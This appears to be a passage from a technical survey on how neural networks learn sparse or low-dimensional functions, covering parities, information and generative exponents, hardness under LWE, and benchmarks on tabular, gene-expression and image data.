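A very wide network can fit its training data while its first-layer weights hardly move. Training then fits a linear function of fixed random features, so the leap does not matter. The first column of requirements in the table depends only on the degree of f, because the same fixed features must work for every possible support. The roughly d^s/s! parities of s inputs are uncorrelated, like the columns of a Hadamard matrix, so a modest number of features can represent only a small share of them. Feature learning avoids this limit by building features for the one support present in the data.

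Gradient training needs an initial signal to find the active inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* proves that gradient descent can learn labels that depend on s hidden patterns in the input, even when the label is their parity, whereas linear models on fixed features need a size exponential in s. It assumes, among other things, that each relevant pattern is individually correlated with the label. When the patterns are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, a parity label has no such correlation, and no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing.

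### Width as a parallel search

The parity results above mostly assume unlimited fresh data. Edelman and colleagues studied parities with fixed datasets, in about 200,000 training runs. Their networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 units, and their datasets had 100 to a million observations.

Wider networks learned parities from fewer observations, in fewer steps and with a higher chance of success. Standard bounds on the error, by contrast, get worse as the number of weights grows. With 100 inputs, the wider networks generalised perfectly from far fewer than d^s observations, the number that fixed kernels require. At some widths, the success rate fell as the dataset grew, but this did not happen in wider networks.

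One explanation is that hidden units start from different random weights, so some need less data than others to find the active inputs, and a wider network contains more of these units. The theory quantifies this for sparse starting weights, where each unit begins connected to only q randomly chosen inputs. With d = 100 inputs, s = 4 of them active, and q = 10, about one unit in 19,000 starts connected to all four active inputs. That unit needs on the order of 10³ observations to distinguish them from its other six inputs, instead of 100³ to distinguish them among all 100. Sparse starting weights therefore reduce the amount of data needed but require a much wider network.

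The same trade-off appears in their lower bound. If the product of the numbers of weights, steps and observations is well below the number of possible supports, there is at least one parity that gradient descent with slightly perturbed gradients has little chance of learning.

The experiments used standard SGD, and the advantage of width appeared with ordinary dense starting weights as well as sparse ones. Starting each unit with two nonzero weights worked best, but this modification favours the input axes, so the lower bounds for rotation-equivariant training do not apply. The proofs also use particular learning rates and penalties that change between steps.

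### Single-index functions

For a single-index function f(x) = φ(w·x) of normal inputs, the information exponent is the counterpart of the leap. It is defined using the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under the normal distribution. Those of degree one to three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent is the lowest degree ℓ ≥ 1 at which φ has a nonzero Hermite coefficient.

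Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, show with one hidden unit why this degree matters:

1. A random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with w.
2. The part of the expected gradient that points along w is proportional to this correlation raised to the power ℓ − 1, so its size is about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2).
3. The squared length of the noise in a gradient averaged over n observations is about d/n.
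4. The step's correlation with w is therefore about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2)·√(n/d). It exceeds the starting value of 1/√d only if n is greater than d^(ℓ−1).

For ℓ = 1, the signal has constant size and the noise is d/n, as in the first-step calculation, so training needs on the order of d observations.

The exponent also applies when only one input is active. The function x₁³ − 3x₁ has ℓ = 3, because its covariance with x₁ is zero. With d = 10,000 normal inputs, online SGD would need about d², or 100 million, observations. Fitting a separate cubic curve to each input and keeping the best would need only order log d. An active input can therefore have a strong effect alone that barely affects the first gradient steps.

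### Two targets of equal statistical difficulty

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether this difficulty appears in practice. They drew a random direction w of length one in d = 500 dimensions and generated noise-free responses φ(w·x) from two functions:

φ₁(z) = tanh(z)/0.628,

φ₂(z) = [tanh(z) − 3.422·tanh³(z) + 2.551·tanh⁵(z)]/0.1275.

The coefficients of φ₂ make it uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree four or less when z is normal, so its information exponent is at least 5. Both functions are infinitely smooth, and Schmidt-Hieber's theorem gives them the same fast rate, close to 1/n.

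The networks were fully connected, with ReLU activations and one, two or three hidden layers of 100 units. They were trained with SGD for 150 passes over 75,000 to 250,000 observations. At every depth, they learned φ₁ easily, even from the smaller samples, but had difficulty with φ₂. The exponent predicts this result, since 500⁴ is about 60 billion.

In his reply, Schmidt-Hieber points out that the experiment only "seemingly" contradicts his theory. He cites his simulations with Eckle, in which deep networks came close to the theoretical bounds on regression problems and even partly learned the multiplication network that his proof constructs. This worked only with carefully chosen starting weights, and he suggests restarting training when it gets stuck at a large training error.

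The reply is correct about the theorem, which includes any failure to minimise the training error in the term Δ_n, but it is less convincing as practical advice. A random direction in 500 dimensions has less than a one in ten billion chance of having a correlation above 0.3 with w, so ordinary restarts would hardly improve the starting point. A careful start would have to use information about w.

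The amount of data is not the obstacle either. φ₂(z) exceeds 1.02 only when z lies between about 0.14 and 0.59, so averaging the input vectors of all observations with a response above 1.02 gives a vector that points roughly along w. With 75,000 observations, this average has a correlation of about 0.87 with w.

The experiment shows that gradient training can miss a simple low-dimensional structure that the data clearly contain. It does not test inactive inputs, because a random direction is dense and all 500 inputs are active. With normal inputs, rotation equivariance would imply the same failure on φ₂(x₁), which has one active input. Ghorbani and colleagues used uniform inputs, so the failure might not extend to φ₂(x₁), because a dense weighted sum of uniform inputs is nearly normal but a single uniform input is not.

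### Transforming the response

Averaging the inputs with large responses works because it replaces y with a variable, equal to 1 if y > 1.02 and 0 otherwise, that is correlated with w·x although y is not. The generative exponent k is the lowest degree at which some transformation of y is correlated with a polynomial of w·x. It is never larger than the information exponent and can be much smaller. For φ₂ it is 1, and Chen and colleagues note that it is at most 2 for every polynomial φ. For φ(z) = z²·exp(−z²), it is 4.

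In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) extend this exponent to functions of several directions. As in a staircase, each direction found can help reveal the next, and k is the largest exponent at any stage. They prove that about d^max(1,k/2) observations are enough, and that algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data need this many. This class covers many known polynomial-time methods. At each stage, their algorithm builds a matrix from the observations and extracts its leading directions, without using a neural network.

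SGD can use the generative exponent if it reuses observations. After a step on an observation, the weights contain a multiple of y·x, so the next gradient on the same observation depends on a nonlinear function of y. Damian and colleagues cite several proofs that SGD with reused data learns single-index functions in this way. Ghorbani and colleagues trained their networks on every observation 150 times, but the networks still had trouble with φ₂, so reuse under ordinary settings may not be enough.

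These results for general directions all require at least order d observations. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs fewer when the direction is sparse. If w has s nonzero entries, with s much smaller than √d, the algorithm recovers w from about s^k observations, up to powers of logarithms, and no statistical query algorithm can do substantially better. For d = 10,000, s = 5 and k = 4, s^k is 625, compared with 100 million for a dense direction. For k = 1, the algorithm needs close to s observations, which is nearly the fewest any method could use.

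This result uses an ordinary network with a single hidden layer, but trains it with a generalised gradient and perturbs the weights in a way designed for sparse directions. It shows that gradient-based training can adapt to the number of active inputs when the analyst builds sparsity into the procedure. In Chen and colleagues' calculation for standard SGD, given above, the resources needed for training depend on d.

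### Data from a random walk

Parities are hard to learn partly because the observations are independent. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) considers juntas, functions of many binary inputs that depend on only s of them. The observations come from a random walk, where each step flips at most one randomly chosen input. If the response changes, the flipped input must be active.

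One could record these flips directly. If the response is the parity of five active inputs out of 10,000, and one of the inputs flips at every second step on average, it would take about 46,000 steps for every active input to flip at least once. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that a ReLU network trained by gradient descent can extract the same information from a number of observations nearly proportional to d for any fixed s, provided that every active input changes the response often enough when it flips.

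This too requires a modified algorithm. It updates the first layer with one large step on a temporal-difference loss, which compares the change in the network's output between consecutive observations with the change in the response. It then trains the second layer on the ordinary squared error. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that gradient descent with large batches and standard losses gains no comparable advantage from the random walk. Their experiments suggest that small-batch SGD on the squared error sometimes does.

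### Hardness for every algorithm

Query lower bounds apply only to restricted classes of algorithms, so a different training method might avoid them. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) proves a limit for all efficient algorithms, under an assumption about the hardness of learning with errors (LWE). LWE is the problem of distinguishing noisy linear equations in a secret vector, modulo a whole number, from purely random ones. Much of modern cryptography relies on this problem being hard.

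If every algorithm for LWE takes at least exponential time in the length of the secret, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all juntas whose number of active inputs grows faster than log log d · log log log d. This threshold grows extremely slowly. With base-two logarithms it is 8 at d = 65,536, although the theorem describes growth and does not set a limit at any particular d. A weaker assumption about LWE gives a higher threshold, such as √(log d)·(log log d)².

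The theorem holds even if the labels have no noise and the algorithm may return any function that predicts well, including a neural network of any size. Trying every possible support takes time of order d^(C·s) for some constant C. Vardi shows that, under the stronger assumption, no algorithm can reduce the exponent by much more than a factor of log s·log log d. The minimax theory allows s to grow almost as fast as log n, so if the assumption holds, then for some functions it covers, no efficient training procedure can reach the minimax rate.

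However, the result concerns the worst case over all input distributions as well as all juntas, so it does not show that juntas are hard to learn when the inputs are independent or come from any real dataset. It also does not rule out efficient learning when s is fixed, since d^(C·s) is then a polynomial in d. That polynomial can still be very large, though. For five active inputs among 20,000 genes, even d⁵ is more than 10²¹.

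## Real data: inactive inputs and other kinds of low dimension

With real data nobody knows f, so researchers cannot calculate the excess risk or count the active inputs. They can only compare methods on held-out observations. On gene-expression data with far more genes than samples, plain networks do worse than networks that select inputs or were pretrained on many synthetic tables. But linear methods sometimes do nearly as well, and so does a model that uses combinations of all the genes. Good predictions from such data therefore do not show that only a few genes matter. The idea of inactive inputs fits images even less well, and other kinds of low-dimensional structure may explain more.

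### Two small gene-expression datasets

Feng and Simon tested their sparse-input network on two datasets. One contains 71 measurements of how fast a bacterium produces riboflavin, with the activity of 4,088 genes as inputs. The other has 12,625 gene expression levels for each of 128 leukaemia patients, and the task is to predict which of two molecular types a patient has. Feng and Simon trained each method on four-fifths of the data, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

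| Method | Riboflavin, mean squared error | Inputs kept | Leukaemia, error rate | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-input network | 0.116 (0.009) | 45 | 0.149 (0.012) | 44 |
| Plain network with ridge penalty | 0.145 (0.014) | 4,088 | 0.183 (0.015) | 12,625 |
| Lasso | 0.128 (0.009) | 20 | 0.141 (0.011) | 44 |
| Sparse additive model | 0.148 (0.015) | 33 | 0.231 (0.015) | 47 |
| Random forest | 0.206 (0.020) | – | 0.179 (0.011) | – |

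The selection penalty lowered the network's error by about a fifth on both datasets, but each test set contained only about 14 riboflavin measurements or 26 patients. On the leukaemia data, the errors of the two networks differ by less than one patient per test set, and those of the sparse-input network and the lasso by about a fifth of a patient. Averaging over 30 splits reduces the effect of a lucky split, but every split reuses the same 71 or 128 samples, so the standard errors understate how much the results might change with new samples.

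The lasso did about as well as the sparse-input network, although the lasso cannot represent interactions. Either the interactions are weak or there are too few data to estimate them. With 57 training observations and five active genes among 4,088, the minimax search term is about 0.6 if constants are set to one. Samples this small can show that a selection penalty probably helps a network, but not whether the network predicts nearly as well as an oracle.

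The penalty made a larger difference on data with more observations than inputs. Feng and Simon predicted how strongly short protein fragments bind to three variants of an immune receptor. Each fragment has nine amino acids, each described by 33 numbers, so there are 297 inputs. For the variant with 3,370 observations, the mean squared error was 0.147 for the sparse-input network, 0.161 for a random forest and about 0.25 for both the plain network and the lasso. Binding depends on interactions between amino acids, which explains the lasso's poor result but not the plain network's.

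The fitted sparse-input network kept 154 inputs on average, including some from each of the nine positions, so it found no inactive positions. Its advantage probably came from dropping redundant descriptions of the same amino acid.

### Uninformative columns in ordinary tables

Most tables have far more rows than columns. In 2022 the best methods for them were usually tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree ensembles with networks on 45 datasets in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* They tried about 400 settings of each method on each dataset.

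They then changed the tables to find out why the trees did better. Removing the half of the columns that a random forest ranked as least important hardly affected boosted trees. A model trained only on the removed half predicted poorly, so most of these columns were uninformative and not just duplicates of better ones. Removing such columns narrowed the gap between the trees and a ResNet (a fully connected network with shortcuts between layers), and adding columns of random noise widened it.

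A further experiment rotated the inputs at random. The ResNet's accuracy stayed the same, as expected from its rotation equivariance, but every other method got worse, and the networks now outperformed the trees. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, so it benefits when individual columns are meaningful. Rotation replaces every column with a mixture of all of them.

The gap had other causes besides uninformative columns. When Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training responses, the trees lost accuracy but the networks hardly did, which suggests that the true functions were irregular and that the networks were already failing to fit the irregular part. The benchmark also excluded every dataset with more than one column per ten rows, so it does not test the case d > n.

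According to *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch can now match or beat boosted trees on ordinary tables with up to 100,000 rows.

Pretrained models have also become more robust to uninformative columns. In *TabPFN* (2022), the first version of the TabPFN network, which was pretrained on synthetic tables, lost accuracy when uninformative columns were added. Plain networks did too, but a boosted-tree method's accuracy stayed nearly constant. The paper suggested including more uninformative columns in the synthetic training tables.

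The second version's training tables do contain such columns. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) generate each table from a random network of causes and effects, and sometimes merge several unconnected networks. Columns from a part unconnected to the response then carry no information about it.

Hollmann and colleagues tested the model on real tables by adding randomly shuffled copies of existing columns. Shuffling keeps a column's distribution but destroys its relation to the response. The new TabPFN was very robust to these columns, whereas a plain network was not. Hu and Ghelichi found similar robustness in simulations. The architecture also changed between the two versions of TabPFN, so the new training tables may not be the only reason for the improvement. Hollmann and colleagues tested tables with at most 500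 columns and warn against assuming that the results extend to wider ones.

### Pretrained models with thousands of genes

TabPFN's robustness did not extend to thousands of genes. Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN-Wide*, used the second version to identify cancer subtypes in five datasets with 14,000 to 19,000 genes, and its average ROC-AUC was 0.81. They then continued training the same network on synthetic tables with up to 5,000 columns, most of them noisy weighted sums of a few original columns. This raised the average to 0.97 without changing the architecture, so the earlier limit must have come mainly from the training tables.

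Kolberg and colleagues also ran a test close to the definition of inactive inputs. They simulated genetic data in which a small share of the variants affects a trait, then kept these variants fixed and added more and more irrelevant ones. TabPFN-Wide and boosted trees lost the least accuracy. The ROC-AUC of TabICL, another pretrained model, quickly fell towards 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Qu and colleagues note that TabICL compresses each row into a few vectors before it uses the responses. This may explain the failure, because the model has to discard information before it can use the responses to identify the relevant inputs. Their newer version of TabICL adds the responses before the compression.

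More recent models do well on real tables with many more columns than rows. *TabOmics* (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 46 classification tasks, 29 of which have more than 6,000 inputs. Its small pretrained model had an average ROC-AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.942 for TabPFN-3.5, 0.915 for boosted trees and 0.910 for logistic regression with an elastic net, a penalty on both absolute and squared weights. The comparison includes no plain network, and some of the tasks may share patients, so their results may not be independent.

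TabPFN-3.5 uses at most 768 inputs in one pass, and averaging eight passes covers about 6,000. A single pass still reached an average of 0.929. Unless the model chooses its inputs by their relation to the labels, this suggests that many genes carry similar information, so a model can leave out most of them and perform almost as well.

In simulations with 50 training samples and three to seven informative inputs, TabOmics predicted better than chance even with 30,000 inputs. With that many inputs, five of them informative, the minimax search term is about 0.9 with constants set to one, so this is close to the limit of what any method could achieve.

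The breast cancer tasks are a rare case where researchers know roughly which inputs are active, because the subtype labels are calculated from the expression of 50 genes, the PAM50 set. TabOmics ranked some of these genes among the highest. López-García and colleagues point out that this shows agreement with the definition of the labels and does not confirm any biology. Knowing the definition helps in testing adaptivity, because a network trained only on these 50 genes would be close to an oracle. Comparing it with a network trained on all the genes would measure how much the inactive inputs increase the error on real data.

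### Few genes or few combinations of genes

*GeneICL* (Bohl, Theus and colleagues, 2026) studied harder tasks, such as predicting how patients respond to treatment. The table gives some of its average results for 27 classification and 25 regression tasks. R² is the share of the response's variance that the predictions explain.

| Method | ROC-AUC, classification | R², regression |
|---|---|---|
| GeneICL, averaged predictions | 0.742 | 0.274 |
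| Linear model with elastic net | 0.735 | 0.262 |
| TabFM, a large pretrained model | 0.721 | 0.268 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 0.705 | 0.207 |
| Plain network | 0.684 | 0.016 |

The plain network's very low R² exaggerates its failure. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the responses, so with better scaling they could have explained roughly 17 per cent of the variance. That is still well below the elastic net's 26 per cent, even though Bohl and colleagues tuned both methods.

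The elastic net came much closer to the best pretrained model in Bohl and colleagues' comparison than in López-García and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Bohl and colleagues tried 50 settings in tuning, while López-García and colleagues tried five. The tasks also differ. Gene expression partly defines a cancer subtype, but it is only loosely related to a patient's response to treatment.

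GeneICL's inputs are principal components of the standardised genes rather than the individual genes. These components are uncorrelated weighted sums of all the genes, ordered by how much of the variance they capture, and GeneICL keeps enough of them to explain 90 per cent of it. Rotating the standardised genes would leave the components unchanged apart from their signs, so the model cannot favour functions of a few genes over functions of a few mixtures of genes.

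This method works because genes vary together, so a moderate number of components summarises thousands of them. If the genes varied independently and only a few mattered, the lower bounds for rotation-equivariant methods would make it a poor choice. The elastic net, which can favour a few individual genes, predicts almost as well on the same tasks. We therefore cannot use prediction error on these tasks to determine whether the responses depend on a few genes or on a few combinations of many.

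### Images and text

In a photograph, each pixel and colour channel is a separate input. Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*, trained a plain network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 58.3 per cent of the test images correctly with all 3,072 inputs and 47.5 per cent with only 50, chosen at random. (They removed inputs to make the labels harder to predict, not to study sparsity.)

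This result would be very unlikely if only a few inputs were active. If the label depended on five inputs that were independent of the others, a random choice of 50 would miss all five 92 per cent of the time, and accuracy in those cases would be about 10 per cent. The experiment shows that the information is spread across the image, but not that every pixel matters, because neighbouring pixels are similar.

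The relevant pixels also change from one photograph to the next. A cat can appear on the left or the right, so a pixel that shows background in one image may be relevant in another. The relevant inputs also change in text when each word position is an input, because a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence from many positions.

### Other low-dimensional structures

A problem with many active inputs can be simple in other ways. Each example in the table has about 1,000 inputs, but only the first has inactive ones.

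| Structure | Example | Suitable method | Unsuitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few active inputs | The response is x₁x₂, and all inputs are independent | Network with a group lasso | Nearest neighbours |
| Data near a low-dimensional surface | Each observation is a row of pixels with one blurred spot, and the response is the spot's position | Nearest neighbours | Selecting five pixels |
| Composition of small parts | A function combines independent inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on | Deep network with matching connections | Selecting five inputs |
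| Few directions | The response is tanh of a weighted sum of all the inputs, which are independent | Fully connected network, given enough data | Selecting five inputs |

In the spot example, only the position varies, so the data lie on a curve. Selecting five pixels fails because the spot misses all of them in most images. Nearest neighbours works because two images are close when their spots overlap, and with 300 images, neighbouring spots are only about three pixels apart on average. The same method fails on x₁x₂ because of the 998 inactive inputs.

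If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, or the output depends on only a few directions, that remains true after the inputs are rotated. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore benefit from both kinds of structure, although finding a dense direction can take a very large number of observations. Rotation generally destroys inactive inputs and the arrangement of inputs in pairs, so a method must use the original axes to benefit from them.

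### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated the dimension of two image collections in three ways. The estimates ranged from 13 to 37 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and from 9 to 28 for CIFAR-10, which has 1,024 inputs.

They proved that the empirical risk minimiser in a suitable class of ReLU networks has an excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+k)), up to logarithmic factors, for any k above the Minkowski dimension of the data. The function f may depend on all d inputs. Like Schmidt-Hieber's proof, theirs approximates f by a polynomial in each of many small cubes, but it uses cubes only where there are data, so the network needs far fewer weights.

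This reduces the curse of dimensionality but may not remove it. With β = 2 and k = 30, the exponent is 4/34, so halving the error would take about 360 times as many observations, compared with 19 times as many when k = 13. If the higher estimates are right, fast learning from images requires either a very smooth f or some further structure.

Nakada and Imaizumi also trained networks with the Adam optimiser on 128 inputs, all of which affected the response. The data lay on spheres of dimension 4, 16, 64 or 100, and n ranged from 100 to 1,000. The error was lower on spheres of lower dimension, and it fell faster with n for dimensions 4 and 16 than for 64 and 100. Under the theorem's rate, ten times as many observations would divide the error by about 3.2 in dimension 4 but by only 1.1 in dimension 100. Ordinary training benefited from the data's low dimension without a special penalty, although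 most of the sample sizes exceeded the number of inputs.

Their test on real images is less conclusive. They added noise of up to 100 dimensions to MNIST and trained on 100 to 500 images. The error fell roughly like n^(−0.20) without noise and n^(−0.16) with the most noise. But noise also makes the digits harder to recognise, so the higher dimension may not be the only cause of the slower rate.

### Functions composed of small parts

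Tomaso Poggio and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper, *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, that deep networks succeed because most functions of practical interest are compositions of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. They show that every efficiently computable function has this form. Intuitively, a program that finishes in a reasonable time performs a limited number of steps, each involving only a few values.

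Schmidt-Hieber's theorem gives fast rates for many such functions, but only for networks that nearly minimise the training error. This condition matters for functions such as the parity of many inputs, which is composed of two-input products arranged in a tree, but which gradient training has great difficulty learning. Composition can therefore explain why a good network of moderate size exists, but not by itself why training finds one. The position paper also lists learnability and optimisation among the open questions.

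*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies a kind of composition that networks can learn. Their random hierarchy model generates an input in several levels. A class label produces a short group of high-level features, each of these produces a group of lower-level features, and so on down to the inputs. At every step the model picks at random among m groups that are interchangeable, like synonyms.

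With groups of two and L levels, there are 2^L inputs, all of which can matter. Deep networks needed a number of training examples of about

(number of classes)·m^L.

For ten classes, m = 5 and L = 3, the number of examples needed is 1,250, while the model can generate about 780,000 different inputs. This number grows only as a power of the number of input variables, because L grows as the logarithm of the number of variables. For shallow networks, it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

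Deep networks succeed at about the sample size where the correlations between small groups of inputs and the label exceed the sampling noise. Interchangeable groups have the same correlations with the label, so a network can learn to treat them alike, and then do the same at the next level. Training can't start this way on a parity, because small groups of its inputs are uncorrelated with the label.

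### When learning sparse features does harm

Learning features can also make predictions worse. *Learning Sparse Features Can Lead to Overfitting in Neural Networks* (Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2022) compared networks that learn their features with methods that keep them fixed. The targets were smooth random functions on a sphere, for which no direction matters more than any other. The fixed-feature methods generalised better, even with many inputs.

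Feature learning tends to concentrate the network on a limited number of hidden-unit directions. Each ReLU unit adds a sharp bend to the fitted function, and a function with few bends approximates a smooth one poorly. Suppose f depends only on the distance from the origin in two dimensions, so its contour lines are circles. The contour lines of a network with a few ReLU units are made of a few straight pieces. A regular hexagon inscribed in a circle falls short of it by up to 13 per cent of the radius, but a regular polygon with 60 sides falls short by at most 0.14 per cent. A very wide network with fixed random features spreads its bends over many directions, so its fitted function is much smoother.

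Concentrating on a few directions therefore helps when f depends only on those, but it is harmful when f varies smoothly in every direction.

Petrini and colleagues found the same effect when they trained fully connected networks to classify images. Networks that learned features generalised worse than those with fixed features, and their predictions were less smooth under small deformations of the image, which rarely change what it shows. They suggest that this loss of smoothness explains the higher error. Modern image networks, such as convolutional ones, do benefit from learning features on the same data. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can learn a few local patterns without relying on a few fixed pixels.
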